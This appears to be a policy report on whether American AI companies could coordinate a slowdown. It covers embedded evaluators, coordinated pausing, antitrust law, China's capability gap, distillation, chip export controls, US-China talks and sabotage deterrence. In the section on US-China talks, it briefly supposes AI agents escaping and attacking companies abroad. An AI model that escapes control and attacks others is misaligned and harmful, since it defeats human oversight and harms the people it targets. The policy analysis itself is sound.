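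Evaluators who work inside a company could notice sooner if it broke a common limit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants American law to require such evaluators, with the same access as employees, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators. To support a common limit, these evaluators would need permission to tell rivals, or at least a regulator, that a company had broken it. Companies are used to letting auditors see their secrets, but auditors don't normally report what they find to competitors.

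An agreement also has to specify what happens after a warning. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, who pause related work until they have suitable safeguards. OpenAI acted alone when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal tests. Under such a scheme, that failure could have slowed Anthropic and Google too.

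### Competition law

American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint limit on research could closely resemble such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous, but a court might not accept that difference as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself endangered public safety, and said such arguments belonged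 in Congress.

Companies have more freedom to set standards together. Gan notes that under a federal statute, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of condemning such collaboration outright. Shared safety tests may well qualify, but an agreement to do less research is much less likely to. A law firm he cites says that even the Accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

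A company can avoid the antitrust problem by slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, or by asking for a law that binds everyone. American courts let rivals lobby the government together, so the request in the employees' letter was legally safe. The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power in 2020 to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. David Sacks was right that AI companies can slow down separately without anyone's permission, but they may well need the government's approval for a joint agreement.

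## Whether China would overtake if American companies slowed

If the American frontier companies slowed together, Chinese companies could continue. How soon they would take the lead depends on how far behind they are, how much of their progress comes from following American companies, and how hard they are trying to get ahead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the gap as the time between an American model reaching a score on its capabilities index and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Each score has a margin of error, which matters because the models are close together. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3, with a margin of 141.9 to 148.4. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, it was four months behind Google, and if it was at the top, it was two weeks ahead of OpenAI's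 GPT-5. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the measured gap also jumps whenever either side releases a model.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, reported that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models are rated around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage is hard to interpret because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6% without changing any votes. Two models may also seem almost equally good on everyday questions but differ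 greatly on long programming tasks, so the Stanford figure is compatible with a seven-month gap.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open and closed models. Both of the open models in its published results were Chinese. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

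Press reports and company claims can make Chinese models seem closer to the best American ones than tests suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, but in AISI's tests it matched only older versions of Claude. Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but AISI and its American counterpart judged it to be about six months behind in hacking, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Kimi K3 also trailed by a wide margin on a test based on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

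Estimates based on release dates probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead, for a total of about nine months. The gap may also have widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models.

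### Where the lead comes from

The present gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show what would happen if American companies slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those it develops itself and those it gets from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

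The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much copying narrows the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lead close to the one Epoch AI measures.

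A sixteenfold disadvantage is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, distillation is worth two doublings, the same as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The 3.25-month figure fits older trends fairly well. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods added roughly another threefold. Progress at that combined rate would make up a sixteenfold disadvantage in a little over a year.

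The result depends heavily on the ratio of 16. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five, apparently because it counts all the chips in each country, not just those of the leading companies. By the same rule, a ratio of five implies a lead of only 7.5 months, so distillation would hardly be needed to explain the present gap. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*), which would imply a lead of 11 to 22 months.

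### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies used less computing power for research, or if they instead kept developing models but released them later. The table applies the IFP rule to the first case, under two assumptions about how much Chinese companies would gain by distillation. Leads are in months.

| Computing power American companies keep | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
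|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

If American companies halved their computing power, they would lose at most half their present lead. If they cut it to a quarter, they might lose the whole lead, although distillation alone could only bring Chinese companies level. If all the American companies cut capability research from 64% of their computing power to 19%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, they would lose about 5.7 months and still be slightly ahead on the less favourable assumption. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing power would erase a chunk of America's lead but probably not all of it.

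In the table, the cut reduces the American lead once, and both countries' computing power then grows at the same rate. If the United States instead froze its companies' computing power while China's doubled every year, it would lose another 3.25 months of its lead each year. Companies with fewer chips would also run fewer experiments and so make fewer discoveries, and the rule may not fully account for this.

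Delaying releases might even widen the real gap. Suppose American companies now wait two months to release a new model, and Chinese models are seven months behind the released ones. Chinese companies are then nine months behind the best model in existence. If American companies waited another six months, Chinese companies would be 15 months behind the best model if they stayed seven months behind the released ones. But based on ChinaTalk's estimate of where Chinese companies would be without American help, their own research would probably keep them within 13 or 14 months of the best model. They would then be only five or six months behind the models on sale, so the gap would look smaller to customers although it had grown.

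The worst case for the United States is that its AI companies stop completely. scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will need to catch up. The first is about seven months by Epoch AI's measure, but the second could be longer if the leader's progress was helping the follower. If Chinese companies can build on what they have copied as though they had developed it themselves, they might catch up with a stationary American frontier in seven months. They might need 13 months if they can only use it to imitate and have to get past the frontier by their own efforts.

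CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a reason to fear the shorter time. It argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from every American model they distil, and that these gains could soon help them automate research. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

### How much China depends on copying

Distillation can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, had reported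 16 million, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells the models that these companies copy. The number of messages also doesn't show how much the companies learned from them.

Some specialists think distillation is overemphasized. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that its benefits are very uneven and that most of it is a fairly harmless way to clean up existing data. War on the Rocks attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own change to reinforcement learning, and predicts that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique and objects to the charge of theft.

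If Chinese companies are unusually efficient, an American slowdown would hold them back less than IFP's estimate suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that they are, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. China's discoveries also spread to American companies. But companies can follow a leader without distilling its models. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training, according to Epoch AI. Knowing that something works helps a great deal, and a slowdown would deprive Chinese companies of that knowledge too.

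Other estimates suggest that American help matters a lot. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. If it is now three to six months, as researchers cited by Hindustan Times estimate, it could grow to roughly six to 12 months.

American companies have begun to make distillation harder, which should help test this. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering that reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find workarounds. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. Customers who use Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the tools it uses, which may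 be enough to train another model. If the gap hasn't grown by late 2027 despite these measures, distillation was probably less important than IFP thought.

Stealing a finished model would be worse than distillation, because it could close the gap in a day. A slowdown wouldn't prevent theft, but it could give companies time to improve their security.

### Chips and export controls

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China narrows that gap by buying, smuggling and renting American chips. The table shows the main American rules and what Chinese companies have done.

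| What Chinese companies want | American rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced chip-making machines | Ban since 2019, with Dutch cooperation | China makes decent chips but not the best ones |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Ban since December 2024 | Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory |
| Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip | Sales approved in January 2026 | Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers |
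| Nvidia's graphics cards for gaming and design | Just below the limits | Chinese companies bought more than a million this year |
| Time on chips in foreign data centres | Tighter rules since autumn 2026 | Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models |

Renting has been the largest of these channels. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. The new rules seem to have had an effect, since Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres that used to serve Chinese customers.

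Chip policy and a slowdown affect the American lead in the same way. Under the IFP rule, doubling the Chinese companies' computing power would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, as much as halving the American companies' would. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If China lost them all, the American lead would grow by about five months. The US government can't recall chips already in China, but it can still affect how many arrive next year.

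80,000 Hours questions the sincerity of some people who say America must not slow down. David Sacks put America's lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", yet as an adviser to Trump he pushed for looser restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. One can defend both positions by arguing, as Nvidia does, that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but only if the sales help America more than the lost months of lead hurt it.

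China could escape export controls by making enough good chips of its own. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. New Chinese chip factories could change this over several years, which is a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to a six-month one.

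### When a lead is large enough to use

Even a reliable estimate of the American lead might not persuade Washington to give some of it up. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI, asked people there how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, whatever the tests show.

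She doesn't think these advantages would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to use that power for AI. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. China's surveillance data is also less useful than it sounds, because companies increasingly improve models with specialised exercises after the initial training.

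Qian's evidence is more reliable for predicting the effects of a short slowdown than a long one, because the supply of talent and chips can change over ten years. Still, if no lead would be large enough to justify slowing down, measuring the lead can't settle the argument.

### What China is racing for

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines for the country's AI+ Initiative. They call for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. He also called for self-reliance in chips and basic software.

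Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who testified to a committee of Congress, described China as running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines such as robots. A country that leads in these could gain a great deal from AI without having the best model. If this description is right, American companies could slow down without prompting China to rush to build the most advanced models, though they might lose customers to cheaper Chinese products.

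But two official texts from 2023 suggest that Chinese officials want more than good applications, though neither mentions superintelligence. In April the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. A month later, Beijing's city government used the same term in a plan that promised developers computing power and data.

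China may also be concentrating on adoption because it has too few chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for an American congressional commission, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it out of necessity. The difference matters a great deal for a long slowdown, because if the chip shortage is the reason, China might well try to reach the frontier once it had the chips.

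China's AI companies are more openly ambitious than its government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more original work "China will forever be a follower". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 to stop distilling other companies' models. He thought imitation could help ByteDance catch up with its rivals but would make it difficult to overtake them, so he accepted falling further behind for a while. A company that only wanted cheap, useful models would have little reason to give up distillation, though ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid American sanctions.

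Chinese AI companies have much less money than their ambitions require. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest more than 53 billion dollars over three years. That is about 18 billion a year, while Amazon expects to spend about 220 billion in 2026 alone. Zhipu lost about 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million in 2024, and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 to raise more money. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that the company had more than 10 billion yuan in cash, about 1.4 billion dollars. A profitable hedge fund backed DeepSeek, but few hedge funds could pay for a data centre like Stargate. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

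Giving models away makes it harder for Chinese companies to earn more. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) suggests several reasons for doing it anyway, including prestige, sales of Chinese cloud services and damage to American companies' revenue. It also argues that state-directed finance can absorb much of the cost. If the Chinese government decided that frontier AI was vital, it could put far more money into the race than these companies' accounts suggest, though money alone wouldn't get the companies the chips they need.

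Speakers at an AI conference at Tsinghua University put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%, and one called even that highly optimistic. They presumably assumed that the American companies would not slow down. A slowdown would raise the odds and could also encourage Chinese investors who now think the frontier is out of reach.

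### Talks between the two governments

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China. An agreement would allow a longer slowdown, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

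These talks build on a narrow agreement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue limits how fast anyone may develop AI. A channel could still help in a crisis. For example, if AI agents from one country escaped and attacked companies in the other, the second country's government could ask whether the attack was deliberate instead of having to guess.

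China has responded coolly in public to the American debate about slowing down. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", Qi reports. He also called for AI that benefits everyone, which commits China to very little. It would be hard to persuade China to join a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, as Amodei wants.

The two countries would also have to check each other's compliance. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity, so a limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a limit on research methods. Rented chips make verification harder, since a Chinese company may be training its model in Norway or Malaysia.

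### Deterrence by sabotage

Without an agreement, states might restrain each other by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and at the extreme could bomb the data centre.

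If such threats work, the United States has less reason to fear that China will overtake it during a slowdown, because it could stop a Chinese project before it became decisive. The same threats make it dangerous for the United States to race far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to stay competitive, so they aren't arguing for a slowdown.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness. Mutual assured destruction deters an attack by promising retaliation afterwards, and a country can usually tell that it has been attacked. To deter by sabotage, a state must act before its rival succeeds, when nobody can be sure how close the rival is. A company can train a model in several places or improve it with research that spies don't notice. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, and the rival might treat the bombing of a data centre as the start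 of a war.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country about to lose a decisive race has a strong reason to attack first. If they are right, a larger American lead could make war more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each government might hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

Mutual restraint works only if both governments take the danger seriously. If Chinese leaders thought they could easily control superintelligence, they might prefer to win the race, and trust alone wouldn't stop them. The argument is also weaker if AI brings a large but not decisive advantage. Neither side would then have much reason to attack, but a country that fell behind could still lose markets, influence and some military strength.
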